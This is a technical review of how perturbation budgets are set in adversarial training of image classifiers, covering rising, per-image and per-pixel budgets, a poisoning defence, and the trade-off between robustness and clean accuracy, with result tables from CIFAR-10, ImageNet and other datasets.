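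LPIPS normally uses AlexNet, an ordinary classifier, which couldn't distinguish the two kinds of picture, although an adversarially trained network could. Addepalli and colleagues therefore compute the distance with a running average of the model they are training, which also avoids training a second network.

In the other kind of batch, the attack has no such penalty and may turn the frog partly into a deer. It first finds a change δ̂ at a reference budget at least as large as 16/255, and then cuts this back to the current budget to get a smaller change δ̃. The model has to match its prediction on the smaller change to a mixture:

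$$f(x+\tilde\delta)\;\approx\;\alpha\, f(x) + (1-\alpha)\, f(x+\hat\delta)$$

Suppose the model gives the clean picture a 90% probability of being a frog and 5% of being a deer, and gives the heavily altered picture 30% and 60%. The weight α falls from 1 to 0.8 over the last quarter of training. At 0.8, the target for the moderately altered picture is 78% frog and 16% deer, instead of the 90% and 5% used in ordinary training. The model can therefore make a less confident prediction about a picture that has begun to look like a deer.

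This uses the model's own prediction in place of a person's. That would make no sense for an undefended network, but large-budget attacks on a robust network tend to produce pictures that look like the class it predicts. The assumption is least reliable for pictures the model misclassifies, and since α never falls below 0.8, the clean prediction still dominates the target.

Addepalli and colleagues compare the method mainly with AWP combined with TRADES, which they describe as the best earlier method that uses no extra training data. At 16/255 they care most about Square Attack and RayS, two attacks that use no gradients, because their changes tend to leave the object recognisable. In the table, ResNet-18 is the smaller network and WideResNet the larger. Imagenette is a ten-class subset of ImageNet with 160×160-pixel images.

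| Dataset and network | Method | Clean | AutoAttack, 8/255 | Square and RayS, 16/255 | AutoAttack, 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | AWP | 80.5% | 49.9% | 27.2% | 19.2% |
| | Oracle-Aligned | 80.2% | 50.9% | 29.6% | 22.1% |
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet | AWP | 85.4% | 56.2% | 30.9% | 23.1% |
| | Oracle-Aligned | 85.3% | 58.0% | 35.3% | 26.6% |
| Imagenette, ResNet-18 | AWP | 82.7% | 57.4% | 42.5% | 28.9% |
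| | Oracle-Aligned | 83.0% | 59.3% | 48.0% | 31.8% |

The model trained at up to 16/255 is more robust at both test budgets and has almost the same clean accuracy. The gains at 8/255 are only one or two points, but they are unlikely to be luck, because three repeated runs of the ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 varied by less than 0.2 points. The larger CIFAR-10 network also improved against attacks measured with other norms, and its accuracy on pictures with ordinary damage rose from 75.8% to 76.8%. Sridhar and colleagues saw losses there at larger budgets, but this gain suggests that those losses may come more from how a model trains at a large budget than from the budget itself.

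The more interesting results come from taking the method apart. Addepalli and colleagues trained versions of the small CIFAR-10 network without some of its components, and tested them with GAMA, a strong gradient attack, as well as with Square Attack:

| Version | Clean | GAMA, 8/255 | GAMA, 16/255 | Square, 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed budget of 16/255, ordinary batches | 71.6% | 47.6% | 25.9% | 31.8% |
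| Rising budget, ordinary batches | 77.2% | 50.5% | 24.9% | 32.0% |
| Full method | 80.2% | 51.4% | 22.7% | 31.2% |

The rising budget alone accounts for 5.5 of the 8.6 points of clean accuracy that the full method gains over the fixed budget, and for most of the gain in robustness at 8/255. The two special kinds of batch add another three points, and their main benefit is a better balance between robustness and clean accuracy. They don't add robustness at 16/255, even against Square Attack, whose changes aren't supposed to stop a person from recognizing the image. A developer who mainly wants to withstand visible attacks might therefore do slightly better without them.

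Even the best CIFAR-10 model here classifies only about a third of the pictures correctly under the recognisable attacks at 16/255. The standard budget is still 8/255. *SORA* (2026), which covers forms of adversarial training that need less computation, uses that budget because earlier work did, and begins with the old definition of adversarial examples as imperceptible.

### Poisoned training data

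A developer has a separate reason to raise the budget if an attacker has already altered the training pictures. *Can Adversarial Training Be Manipulated By Non-Robust Features?* (Tao, Feng and colleagues, 2022) shows how an attacker can change each training picture by at most ε, without changing its label, and still prevent adversarial training at ε from producing a robust model.

The poisoner makes the training pictures easier to classify. Suppose the label y is +1 or −1, and each picture has one strong feature with average value y and many weak features with average value ηy, where η is small. On clean data, an attack with budget ε larger than η can reverse the weak features, so adversarial training teaches the model to ignore them. The poisoner moves each weak feature by ε in the direction of the correct label, which raises its average to (η + ε)y. The attack used in training can then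 reduce the average only to ηy, so the weak features still indicate the correct label and the model learns to use them. The test pictures don't have the poisoner's changes, so an attack of size ε reverses their weak features.

In this simple model, a training budget of ε + η is exactly enough because it cancels the weak features completely. Tao and colleagues prove that 2ε is enough for any data and any poison of size ε. Each original picture lies within ε of its poisoned version, so training at 2ε around the poisoned picture covers everything within ε of the original.

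In one experiment, researchers poisoned all of CIFAR-10 by up to 8/255 and trained a ResNet-18 on it. With a training budget of 8/255, accuracy under AutoAttack was 35.4%, compared with 47.0% when the training data was unpoisoned. Clean accuracy rose from 82.2% to 88.1%, so a developer who checked only clean accuracy would think training had gone unusually well. Raising the training budget to 14/255 on the poisoned data increased AutoAttack accuracy to 48.6% and lowered clean accuracy to 80.0%. The researchers suggest a training budget of about 1.5 to 1.75 times the poison's budget, but warn that finding the right value takes time and that larger budgets may require more data.

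The poisoner must also control most of the dataset. When 80% of the pictures were clean, training with a budget of 8/255 gave 50.6% accuracy under the PGD-20 attack, the same as with no poison. A developer who collects pictures from many independent sources therefore has much less reason to raise the budget than one who accepts a whole dataset from a stranger.

Other poisons are meant to lower clean accuracy, for example to make published pictures useless for training. A budget of 8/255, which many developers already use, can be enough against these. *Perturbation-Induced Linearization* (2026) trained on CIFAR-10 with an existing poison called REM and measured clean accuracy at four training budgets. Accuracy rose from 29.0% at 2/255 to 42.8% at 4/255 and 82.7% at 8/255, then fell to 62.9% at 16/255. Unpoisoned data gave only 60.2% at 16/255, so the drop was due to the larger budget rather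 than the poison.

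## The view that no single budget suits every image

Most developers use the same training budget for every picture. Balaji, Goldstein and Hoffman (2019), in *Instance adaptive adversarial training*, argue that any single budget is too large for some pictures and too small for others. Their example is a CIFAR-10 picture of a bird that can become a picture of a deer with a change of no more than 8/255. Training on it at 8/255 creates the conflict that Addepalli and colleagues described for the frog that comes to look partly like a deer. Other pictures show a deer so clearly that they would still show one after much larger changes, so 8/255 is needlessly small for them.

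The argument depends on the decision boundary, the surface where the answer changes from one label to another. Researchers call an image's distance from it the margin. The boundary that matters is where people would change their answer, but nobody can compute that, so most methods use the current model's boundary instead. An image may lie close to the model's boundary because it is ambiguous, which calls for a smaller budget, or because the model hasn't learned it well yet, in which case it may need harder training. Researchers have built methods on each assumption.

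### Smaller budgets near the boundary

Balaji and colleagues store a budget for every training image and update it on each pass over the data. They first attack the image with PGD at slightly more than its stored budget, ε + γ. If the model still gives the right label, the candidate for the new budget is ε + γ. Otherwise they attack again at ε, and the candidate is ε if the model withstands this attack and ε − γ if it doesn't. The stored budget then moves a small part of the way towards the candidate:

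$$\varepsilon_{\text{new}} = (1-\beta)\,\varepsilon_{\text{old}} + \beta\,\varepsilon_{\text{candidate}}$$

On CIFAR-10 they used γ = 1.9 (in units of 1/255) and β = 0.1. A stored budget of 8 therefore rises to 8.19 if the model withstands the attack at 9.9, stays at 8 if it withstands only the attack at 8, and drops to 7.81 if it withstands neither.

The first five or ten passes use a budget of 8/255 for every image, because an untrained model misclassifies most images, which would shrink all the budgets quickly. Whenever the model misclassifies an unaltered image, it trains on that image instead of an attacked version.

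The average budget settled at about 11/255, with some images well above 8/255 and others below it. When Balaji and colleagues looked at samples, many images with small budgets were ambiguous to a person too, while those with large budgets clearly belonged to one class. They judged this by eye, but it suggests that once training is well under way, the model's boundary is a usable guide to how ambiguous an image is.

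Max-margin adversarial training (MMA), which Ding and colleagues developed at about the same time, uses the margin directly. As Yi, Lai and Li (2026) describe it in *Improving Clean Accuracy via a Tangent-Space Perspective on Adversarial Training*, MMA finds each image's margin on every pass and uses it as the budget:

$$\varepsilon_i = \min\big\{\|\delta\| : \text{the model misclassifies } x_i + \delta\big\}$$

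Training on a change just large enough to fool the model pushes the decision boundary away from the image, so the budget for that image can be larger next time. MMA is mainly meant to increase robustness, whereas Balaji and colleagues wanted to recover accuracy on unperturbed images.

Wong, Schmidt and Kolter (2019), in *Wasserstein Adversarial Examples via Projected Sinkhorn Iterations*, increase the budget during the attack. On CIFAR-10 they start at ε = 0.01 and multiply it by 1.5 after every five steps. The attack stops when the model misclassifies the image or after 50 steps, when ε is about 0.38. Images near the decision boundary therefore get small changes and images far from it get large ones. Oracle-Aligned Adversarial Training also raises ε, but over the course of training and equally for every image.

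For Wong and colleagues, ε limits the Wasserstein distance between the original and altered images, not changes in colour. This distance depends on how much of the picture's brightness has to move and how far. A budget of 0.1 allows 10% of the brightness to move by one pixel.

They give two reasons for using a range. A model trained at one budget may lose its robustness abruptly just above that budget, as the MNIST network of Mądry and colleagues did. Stopping early also keeps the model from training on changes so large that no classifier could withstand them. Their CIFAR-10 network classified 80.7% of clean pictures correctly and 76% under attack at 0.1, compared with 94.7% and 3% for an ordinary network. They didn't train another network at a fixed budget, so the results are evidence for adversarial training with this distance, but not that a range works better than a single value.

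### Larger budgets for uncertain images

Mitkiy, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamic Epsilon Scheduling*, compute each image's budget from three signals:

$$\varepsilon_x = \varepsilon_{\min} + \lambda\big(a\,\tilde g(x) + b\,\tilde H(x) + c\,\tilde u(x)\big), \qquad a+b+c=1$$

g is the size of the loss gradient, which they use as a sign of how close the image is to the boundary. H is the entropy of the model's prediction, which is high when the model spreads its probability over several classes. To get u, they run the model three times with a random part of it switched off and measure how much the predictions vary. The tildes mean that each signal is rescaled to run from 0 to 1 within the batch, so an image's budget can depend on which other images are in the batch.

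All three signals are higher for images that are difficult for the model, so these images get the larger budgets. This is the reverse of what Balaji and colleagues do, and it would give the ambiguous bird more than 8/255 if ε_min were already close to that. Mitkiy and colleagues say that attacking easy images too strongly can destabilise training. They don't discuss the possibility that an image is difficult because it looks like two things.

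*Mitigating Error Amplification in Fast Adversarial Training* (2026) replaces the fixed budget of 8/255 with budgets that depend on each image's rank by the model's confidence.

### Full budget or none

Yi and colleagues attack every image but keep only half of the attacked versions. Their method, TART (tangent direction guided adversarial training), assumes that realistic pictures form a thin, curved surface in the space of all possible pictures. Part of any change to a picture runs along this surface, and the rest, called the normal part, leads away from it. They argue that training on changes with a large normal part distorts the decision boundary and so lowers clean accuracy.

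To estimate the surface, they train an autoencoder, a network that compresses each picture into 128 numbers and reconstructs it from them. They vary one of these numbers at a time, reconstruct the pictures, and find the main direction in which the pictures differ. The 128 directions approximate the surface around the original picture. If they form the columns of a matrix A, the part of a change δ that runs along the surface has length

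$$\big\| A(A^\top A)^{-1}A^\top \delta \big\|$$

In each batch, the half of the images with the larger values keep their full perturbation of up to 8/255. The model trains on the other half unaltered.

This is hard to reconcile with the example of the bird, because a change that stays among realistic pictures is the kind that could turn a bird into a deer. Yi and colleagues prove that a model's error on clean pictures and its error on the training pictures differ by at most four times the total variation distance between the two distributions, a measure from 0 to 1 of how much they differ. But the two errors can't differ by more than 1, so the bound is useless once that distance reaches a quarter. The bound also applies to any kind of change and isn't specific to the normal part.

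Their simulated data gives better support. They placed points on a hemisphere, whose surface they could compute exactly, and compared training on the changes that most closely followed the surface with training on those that least followed it. Training on the changes that most closely followed the surface gave higher clean and robust accuracy in every setting. In one setting, clean accuracy was 95.3% compared with 91.9%, and robust accuracy was 63.1% compared with 57.5%.

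### Different budgets within one picture

Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Accuracy-robustness Trade-off via Pixel Reweighted Adversarial Training*, vary the budget within each picture. They first divided CIFAR-10 pictures into quarters. They trained one network with a budget of 6/255 in the bottom right quarter and 12/255 in the rest, and another with the smaller budget in the top left. The second network was more accurate on clean pictures (78.0% against 76.8%) and under PGD-20 (47.7% against 46.8%), so the location of the smaller budget seems to matter.

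Their full method, PART, keeps the budget at 8/255 in the regions the model relies on and lowers it slightly elsewhere. SIP-AT (salient information preserving adversarial training), the method that Redgrave and Czajka propose, protects the important area completely and lets the attack change everything else. Both multiply the attack's change by a mask, as Huang and colleagues did, but they set the mask by opposite rules:

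| | PART | SIP-AT |
|---|---|---|
| Budget in the important area | 8/255 | 0 |
| Budget elsewhere | 7/255 | 8/255 |
| Source of the map | The model in training | An already robust model, or people |
| Purpose | Make the model concentrate on the object | Let the model keep using fragile details of the object |

PART uses a class activation map, a coarse heat map of how much each region contributes to the model's score for a class. The map is unreliable early in training, so PART uses 8/255 everywhere for the first 20 of 80 passes. For SIP-AT, Redgrave and Czajka take the gradient of a trained network and select the colour values with the largest gradients until these account for half of the total. On the bird photographs, they also tried outlines that people had drawn around the birds.

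The two groups disagree about which details a model should use. Some details predict the class well but are easy for an attacker to erase, and ordinary adversarial training teaches the model to ignore them. Redgrave and Czajka want the model to keep using those that belong to the object. Huang and colleagues' masks similarly shielded the digits on MNIST. This is risky because a real attacker can change the object as well, and Redgrave and Czajka allow such changes in their tests.

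### Whether the gains are real

Lowering the budget for every image usually raises clean accuracy and reduces robustness to larger attacks. A method that lowers it for some images or pixels may be a more complicated way to get much the same effect. The table compares each method with the same network trained at a fixed budget of 8/255, using CIFAR-10 and a test budget of 8/255. Robust accuracy is measured with a 1,000-step PGD attack for instance-adaptive training and with AutoAttack for the other methods.

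| Method | Network | Clean, fixed | Clean, varied | Robust, fixed | Robust, varied |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instance-adaptive | ResNet-18 | 83.2% | 87.3% | 42.4% | 41.2% |
| Instance-adaptive | WideResNet | 86.9% | 91.3% | 44.8% | 46.5% |
| MMA | WideResNet | 83.2% | 84.1% | 44.8% | 50.5% |
| Dynamic Epsilon Scheduling | WideResNet | 83.2% | 85.0% | 44.8% | 53.1% |
| TART | WideResNet | 81.5% | 83.5% | 35.9% | 36.6% |
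| PART | ResNet-18 | 82.6% | 83.4% | 41.6% | 41.7% |
| PART with TRADES | ResNet-18 | 78.2% | 79.4% | 45.1% | 46.0% |

In the most useful comparison, Balaji and colleagues trained networks at every fixed budget from 1/255 to 8/255 and plotted clean accuracy against robust accuracy. Instance-adaptive training did better than the curve through the fixed-budget networks on both CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, which suggests that its benefit doesn't come only from using a smaller budget. However, the fixed budgets stopped at 8/255, and the adaptive ones averaged about 11/255. Sridhar and colleagues found that training with a larger budget than the test budget helps, which may explain some of the robustness but not the higher clean accuracy.

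There are other reasons for caution. Balaji and colleagues didn't use AutoAttack, and they report the WideResNet's clean accuracy as 91.3% in one place and 90.7% in another. The adaptive WideResNet scored higher than the fixed-budget one under direct attack, but lower (58.2% against 62.8%) when the attacks were made on a separately trained copy of each network.

On ImageNet, the benefit looks much more like a trade-off. A ResNet-50 trained at a fixed 16/255 scored 51.0% on clean images, and the adaptive version scored 62.7%. The adaptive version also did better under attack at 4/255 and 8/255, but it did worse at 12/255 and at 16/255, where it scored 22.7% against 35.8%. A smaller fixed budget might well have produced the same pattern, but Balaji and colleagues didn't train one.

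Dynamic Epsilon Scheduling has the largest gain in robustness in the table and the least convincing evidence. Mitkiy and colleagues don't give the values of ε_min, λ or the three weights, so nobody could repeat the experiment from their description. They also name the wrong authors for instance-adaptive training and MMA in their reference list. The MMA figures in the table also come from their experiments, so the same caution applies. Their results, if they held up, would be evidence against giving difficult images smaller budgets.

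Half of TART's training pictures are clean, which helps explain its two extra points of clean accuracy. When Yi and colleagues attacked 75% of the pictures, clean accuracy fell from 83.5% to 82.1%. On CIFAR-10 they didn't compare TART with attacking a randomly chosen half of the pictures, so it isn't clear how much the estimated surface contributes. On Tiny ImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes, clean accuracy rose from 49.9% to 53.2% while accuracy under AutoAttack stayed at about 25%.

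PART's gains are small, but with TRADES both clean accuracy and robustness improved by several times the variation between repeated runs. A move along the same trade-off would have raised one and lowered the other. Without TRADES, only clean accuracy clearly improved, and a uniform budget of 7/255 might have done as well. Zhang, Liu and colleagues also tried budgets from 4/255 to 6/255 outside the important regions, which raised clean accuracy further but slightly reduced robustness.

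Redgrave and Czajka tested both PART and SIP-AT with AutoAttack at several budgets. On CIFAR-10 the result depended heavily on the network:

| Network | Method | Clean | 1/255 | 2/255 | 4/255 | 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | Fixed 8/255 | 74.4% | 68.3% | 62.1% | 49.6% | 28.4% |
| | PART | 80.0% | 75.3% | 70.3% | 58.8% | 34.9% |
| | SIP-AT | 82.3% | 77.7% | 72.4% | 60.2% | 35.1% |
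| WideResNet | Fixed 8/255 | 83.9% | 80.1% | 76.0% | 66.3% | 45.5% |
| | PART | 78.5% | 73.9% | 68.7% | 57.2% | 33.8% |
| | SIP-AT | 86.1% | 81.3% | 75.7% | 63.0% | 36.5% |

On the WideResNet, SIP-AT gains two points of accuracy on clean pictures and loses nine under attacks at 8/255. The two methods are about equal at 2/255. One would expect these results from a smaller fixed budget, and they are a poor trade-off for a developer who cares about attacks at 8/255. The pattern is the same on CIFAR-100, where the WideResNet's clean accuracy rises from 57.4% to 63.9% and its accuracy at 8/255 falls from 17.2% to 13.0%.

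SIP-AT looks much better on the ResNet-18, where it does best at every budget, but the fixed-budget network there is weak. Zhang, Liu and colleagues trained the same type of network at 8/255 and got 41.6% under AutoAttack, compared with 28.4% here. PART also did worse on the larger network than on the smaller one, which is odd. Differences in how well the training settings suited each method could explain much of what the table shows.

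The ResNet-18 results also make it hard to tell which of the two opposite rules is right. PART and SIP-AT both beat the fixed budget, and at 8/255 they are only 0.2 points apart. Their maps are not exact opposites, since PART marks whole regions and SIP-AT marks individual colour values. Still, both methods may have benefited more from reducing the changes somewhere in the image than from choosing the right place to do so.

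The bird photographs allow a comparison with friendly adversarial training, the method that stops an attack once the model misclassifies the picture. These are the results for a ResNet-50:

| Method | Clean | 1/255 | 2/255 | 4/255 | 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed 8/255 | 34.6% | 27.8% | 22.2% | 13.4% | 4.6% |
| PART | 46.7% | 38.0% | 30.1% | 17.5% | 4.2% |
| SIP-AT, gradient maps | 57.2% | 44.0% | 31.7% | 13.7% | 1.6% |
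| SIP-AT, human outlines | 52.3% | 42.7% | 33.7% | 19.6% | 5.0% |
| Friendly adversarial training | 53.2% | 44.0% | 35.3% | 20.9% | 5.6% |

SIP-AT with human outlines beats the fixed budget in every column, so its gain in one column doesn't come from a loss in another. But friendly adversarial training beats it in every column too, without any map. The gradient maps give the best clean accuracy and by far the worst result at 8/255. They often included things outside the bird, such as a feeder, which can help predict the species but doesn't determine it.

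### What the extra measurements cost

On each pass through the data, instance-adaptive training needs one or two attacks per image to find the budget, in addition to the attack that generates the training image. On CIFAR-10, each attack has ten steps, so generating the training images takes two to three times as many steps as usual. On ImageNet, Balaji and colleagues saved time by using 10-step attacks to choose the budget and 30-step attacks for training, but the ResNet-50 still took 92 hours on 64 GPUs.

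Computing the maps for PART raised training time on CIFAR-10 from 1 hour 15 minutes to 2 hours 11 minutes. Zhang, Liu and colleagues suggest updating them only every ten passes, which left clean accuracy slightly higher and robust accuracy slightly lower. Dynamic Epsilon Scheduling needs three extra runs of the model per image, which adds little computation compared with a multi-step attack. Wong and colleagues' growing budget needs no separate measurement and can save steps, because the attack stops as soon as it succeeds.

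TART took only 507 seconds per pass, compared with 406 for standard adversarial training, because Yi and colleagues calculate the surface around each picture beforehand. Storing the results for CIFAR-10 takes two matrices of 3,072 by 128 numbers per picture, or about 157 gigabytes at four bytes per number. The stored surfaces no longer match the pictures if the developer randomly crops or flips them, a common way to get more out of a small dataset. Yi and colleagues therefore trained all their networks without random cropping or flipping, which probably helps explain why even their standard WideResNet reached only 35.9% under AutoAttack.

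SIP-AT needs either people to mark the pictures or a robust network to supply the maps. For CIFAR-10, Redgrave and Czajka used a WideResNet they had already trained with standard adversarial training. Their WideResNets trained this way averaged 83.9% accuracy on clean pictures and 45.5% at 8/255, both higher than the ResNet-18 they then trained with SIP-AT. A developer who can run the larger network would do better to use it directly.

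## How a larger training budget changes robustness and accuracy

A network trained with a larger budget usually withstands larger attacks but makes more mistakes on clean pictures. Tsipras and colleagues describe a simple classification problem in which this trade-off occurs however well the training works, because the best way to classify clean examples relies on features that an attacker can easily reverse.

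### A worked example

Each example has a label y, which is +1 or −1 with equal probability. One strong feature equals y 95% of the time and −y otherwise. There are also many weak features, each drawn from a normal distribution with mean ηy and variance 1. Suppose there are 900 weak features and η = 0.1. A single weak feature has the same sign as the label only 54% of the time. Averaging all 900 reduces the standard deviation to 1/30, so the average is typically about three standard deviations from zero on the correct side, and its sign matches the label 99.87% of the time.

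An attacker with budget ε can move every weak feature by ε towards the wrong label, which moves the average by ε as well. The accuracy of the average is then

$$\Phi\big(30\,(0.1-\varepsilon)\big)$$

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. The strong feature is always +1 or −1, so an attacker with a budget below 1 can't change its sign.

| Test budget ε | Average of the weak features | Strong feature |
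|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99.87% | 95% |
| 0.05 | 93.3% | 95% |
| 0.1 | 50% | 95% |
| 0.2 | 0.13% | 95% |

If training could produce only one of these two rules, it should switch to the strong feature at an ε of about 0.045, where both rules score 95% under attack. Clean accuracy would then drop from 99.87% to 95%, but raising the budget further would not reduce it again as long as ε stayed below 1.

A network can also combine the two kinds of evidence, which makes the change less abrupt. The best combination for an attack of 0.05 gets 97.9% of examples right under that attack and 99.9% of clean examples right. The best combination for an attack of 0.08 gets 98.5% of clean examples right. For attacks of 0.1 or more, the weak features no longer help under attack, and clean accuracy is down to 95%.

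Once ε reaches 2η, or 0.2 here, the attacker can make the weak features of a +1 example look exactly like those of a −1 example. Tsipras and colleagues prove that no classifier can then be both very accurate and robust. If the strong feature is right 95% of the time, a classifier with a clean error of δ has a robust accuracy of at most 19δ. A classifier that gets 99% of clean examples right therefore gets at most 19% right under attack, and more training data doesn't raise that limit.

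The example suggests that a robust classifier should use a pixel only if its correlation with the label is at least about ε. Linear classifiers trained on real images to tell handwritten fives from sevens showed the same pattern. The adversarially trained classifier ignored pixels whose correlation was below a threshold, while the ordinary one gave weight even to very weakly correlated pixels. Ordinary training on only a few of the most strongly correlated pixels produced a more robust classifier than adversarial training did.

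Medical images also seem to contain useful features that small attacks can reverse. *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images* (2026) trained models on datasets from which they could learn only these features, and they still performed well above chance. Adversarially trained models were consistently a little less accurate on ordinary test images when trained with a budget of 8/255 than with 4/255.

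### Robustness at the training budget and beyond it

In 2017, Mądry and colleagues trained a wide network on CIFAR-10 with a budget of 8/255. It classified 87.3% of clean pictures correctly, compared with 95.2% after ordinary training, and 45.8% under PGD-20 at the same budget. On MNIST, the loss of clean accuracy was much smaller. Their network trained at 0.3 classified 98.8% of clean digits correctly and 89.3% under the strongest PGD attack they tried.

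Tsipras and colleagues later trained a narrower CIFAR-10 network at several budgets and attacked each version at its own training budget:

| Training and test budget | Clean | Robust |
|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | 89.6% | 69.9% |
| 4/255 | 86.5% | 57.8% |
| 8/255 | 79.6% | 41.9% |

Ordinary training gave 92.2% clean accuracy, and each doubling of the training budget lowered clean accuracy by more than the one before. The last column mixes the effects of the training and test budgets.

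Separating the two effects requires testing each model at the other's budget. Durgule (2026), in *Geometry Is Not Robustness*, did this with a small network on Fashion-MNIST, a set of greyscale pictures of clothing. Half of the training loss came from clean pictures and half from attacked ones.

| Training budget | Clean | Robust at 0.1 | Robust at 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91.6% | 0% | 0% |
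| 0.1 | 86.0% | 73.0% | 8.4% |
| 0.2 | 84.4% | 75.3% | 68.2% |

Raising the training budget from 0.1 to 0.2 lowered clean accuracy by 1.6 points but raised accuracy against the larger attack by 60 points. Accuracy against the smaller attack also rose slightly. For this network, training at 0.1 makes sense only if the developer is confident that attackers won't go much beyond 0.1.

The MNIST network of Mądry and colleagues probably failed abruptly above its training budget because the digits are mostly black and white. A network can learn to treat every dark grey as black, which works until the attack can push a black pixel past the cut-off. No such simple rule works for colour photographs, and robustness on CIFAR-10 declines more gradually. A ResNet-18 that Addepalli and colleagues trained at 8/255 classified 49.0% of images correctly under GAMA attacks at 8/255, 30.8% at 12/255 and 15.8%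 at 16/255.

Durgule was mainly interested in what happens during the attack. The two robust models' average losses rose almost identically and ended within 0.06 of each other. Durgule concludes that loss curves can't reliably show how robust a model is, because the models' accuracies at 0.2 differed by 60 points. But the curves come from attacks at 0.1, where the accuracies were only two points apart, so one would expect similar curves.

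The directions of the gradients differed much more. At the start of an attack at 0.1, the similarity between one step's gradient and the next averaged 0.76 for the model trained at 0.1 and 0.20 for the one trained at 0.2, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated directions. Recomputing the gradient often can therefore help an attack more against the model trained at 0.2. This result comes from one dataset and one small network, so it may not hold more widely.

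### Networks that are too small for the budget

A network has to be large enough for its training budget. Mądry and colleagues started with a tiny MNIST network, whose first two layers had two and four filters, and repeatedly doubled its size. Even small versions learned to classify digits with ordinary training, but the smallest ones gave every picture the same label when trained with PGD at 0.3.

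An ordinary classifier has to separate the training pictures by class, but a robust one also has to separate all the altered versions around them. That can take a far more complicated boundary, which a small network may be unable to form.

Training reduces the loss, so when attacks often succeed, it can lead to a useless network that ignores the picture. Suppose a network with ten classes gives its chosen label a probability of 99% and divides the rest equally among the others. Its loss is 0.01 when it is right and 6.8 when it is wrong, so if it gets half of the attacked pictures right, its average loss is 3.4. A network that ignores the picture and gives every class a probability of 10% has a loss of only 2.3, whatever the attacker does.

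In *Exploring the Hyperparameter Landscape of Adversarial Robustness* (2019), Duesterwald, Murthi and colleagues found a similar failure when they varied the training budget together with the share of each batch that they replaced with attacked pictures. They tried 50 combinations on MNIST and 50 on SVHN, a set of house-number photographs, and trained each ten times. The test budget stayed at 0.3 for MNIST and 0.03 (about 7.7/255) for SVHN.

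Clean accuracy tended to fall as the training budget or the share of attacked training pictures rose. Robustness rose at first, then dropped sharply when both were high. On MNIST, the drop occurred at budgets of 0.3 and above when every training picture was attacked. On SVHN, the drop was larger and robustness had several separate peaks. Duesterwald and colleagues attribute the drops to the size of their networks, and mention that other researchers had trained a network four times as wide on SVHN at a budget of 0.047 with only attacked pictures.

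Network size may not be the only cause. Shaeiri and colleagues overcame a similar failure without changing the architecture, by starting from an already robust network. Training from random weights may fail to find a robust classifier even when the network is large enough to represent one.

Duesterwald and colleagues suggest that a developer first decide how much clean accuracy to give up, and then search for the most robust model within that limit. They compared three search methods, all of which came close to their best result after about 50 trials. These are the settings that a grid search found:

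| Dataset | Most clean accuracy to give up | Training budget | Share attacked | Clean | Robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | No limit | 0.49 | 86% | 97.4% | 93.4% |
| MNIST | 1.6 points | 0.22 | 49% | 98.0% | 92.7% |
| SVHN | No limit | 0.049 | 48% | 70.9% | 40.0% |
| SVHN | 14 points | 0.032 | 22% | 85.6% | 38.3% |

On SVHN, gaining the last 1.7 points of robustness lowered clean accuracy by almost 15 points, a trade few developers would accept. With no limit on the loss of clean accuracy, the best training budget was about 1.6 times the test budget on both datasets, which agrees with the earlier finding that training somewhat above the test budget can help.

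The MNIST robustness figures are probably too high, because the attack left an undefended network with 17.6% accuracy at a budget of 0.3, whereas Tsipras and colleagues reduced one to 0% at the same budget. Fifty training runs would also take a lot of computing with large photographs.

Changing the share of attacked pictures is partly a second way to adjust the strength of training. In CIFAR-10 experiments at 8/255, Tsipras and colleagues also trained on half clean and half attacked pictures. Clean accuracy rose from 79.6% to 84.7%, and robust accuracy fell from 41.9% to 37.6%. Two developers who report the same training budget of 8/255 may therefore have trained quite differently.

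### Doubling the usual CIFAR-10 budget

Addepalli and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 with four standard methods, at 8/255 and then at 16/255. PGD here means the method of Mądry and colleagues, AWP includes the TRADES loss, and "friendly" is the method that stops an attack early.

| Method | Training budget | Clean | AutoAttack, 8/255 | GAMA, 16/255 | Square, 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 8/255 | 81.12% | 48.58% | 15.77% | 26.47% |
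| | 16/255 | 64.93% | 46.21% | 26.73% | 32.25% |
| Friendly | 8/255 | 84.36% | 48.14% | 15.18% | 25.07% |
| | 16/255 | 75.27% | 47.34% | 22.93% | 29.47% |
| TRADES | 8/255 | 80.53% | 49.42% | 19.27% | 27.82% |
| | 16/255 | 75.30% | 35.12% | 10.10% | 18.87% |
| AWP | 8/255 | 80.47% | 49.87% | 19.66% | 28.51% |
| | 16/255 | 71.63% | 40.55% | 15.92% | 24.16% |

Training with PGD at the larger budget lowers clean accuracy by 16 points and raises accuracy against GAMA at 16/255 by 11 points. If every attack were like this one, the model trained at 16/255 would make fewer mistakes overall only when more than about 60% of pictures were attacked. Few systems are attacked that often, although a developer may care much more about mistakes that an attacker chooses than about ordinary ones.

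Accuracy at 8/255 also falls, by 2.4 points, even though the larger training budget includes every change that the smaller one allows. The model trained at 16/255 gets far fewer answers right before the attack. Under AutoAttack at 8/255, it still classifies correctly 71% of the examples it originally got right, compared with 60% for the model trained at 8/255.

A smaller increase in the training budget lowers clean accuracy much less. Addepalli and colleagues also trained with PGD at 10/255, which gave a clean accuracy of 79.4%. Accuracy under attack was almost unchanged at 8/255, at 48.7%, and rose to 18.2% at 16/255. Most of the loss in clean accuracy therefore occurs between training budgets of 10/255 and 16/255. Clean accuracy also falls steeply as the training budget grows in methods that need less computation. With the method in *SORA*, for example, it falls from 87.9% at 4/255 to 67.7%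 at 16/255.

TRADES and AWP get worse in every column, including under the 16/255 attacks they trained for. Their training attacks search for the change that most increases the KL divergence from the clean prediction, while those in PGD training search for the change that makes the correct label least likely. These aims can conflict. If the model is unsure about a picture of a frog, the KL attack can increase the divergence by making the model more confident that the picture shows a frog.

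Addepalli and colleagues say that the attack based on KL divergence is weaker, and two of their other experiments support this. When they replaced the usual loss with KL divergence in one step of their own method, accuracy under GAMA fell by about 1.6 points at both 8/255 and 16/255. The fixed-budget version of their method, which uses the usual loss for its attack, provides stronger evidence. It matched the clean accuracy of AWP trained at 16/255 but scored ten points higher under GAMA at that budget. The two methods also differ in a few other details, so the choice of attack may not explain the whole gap.

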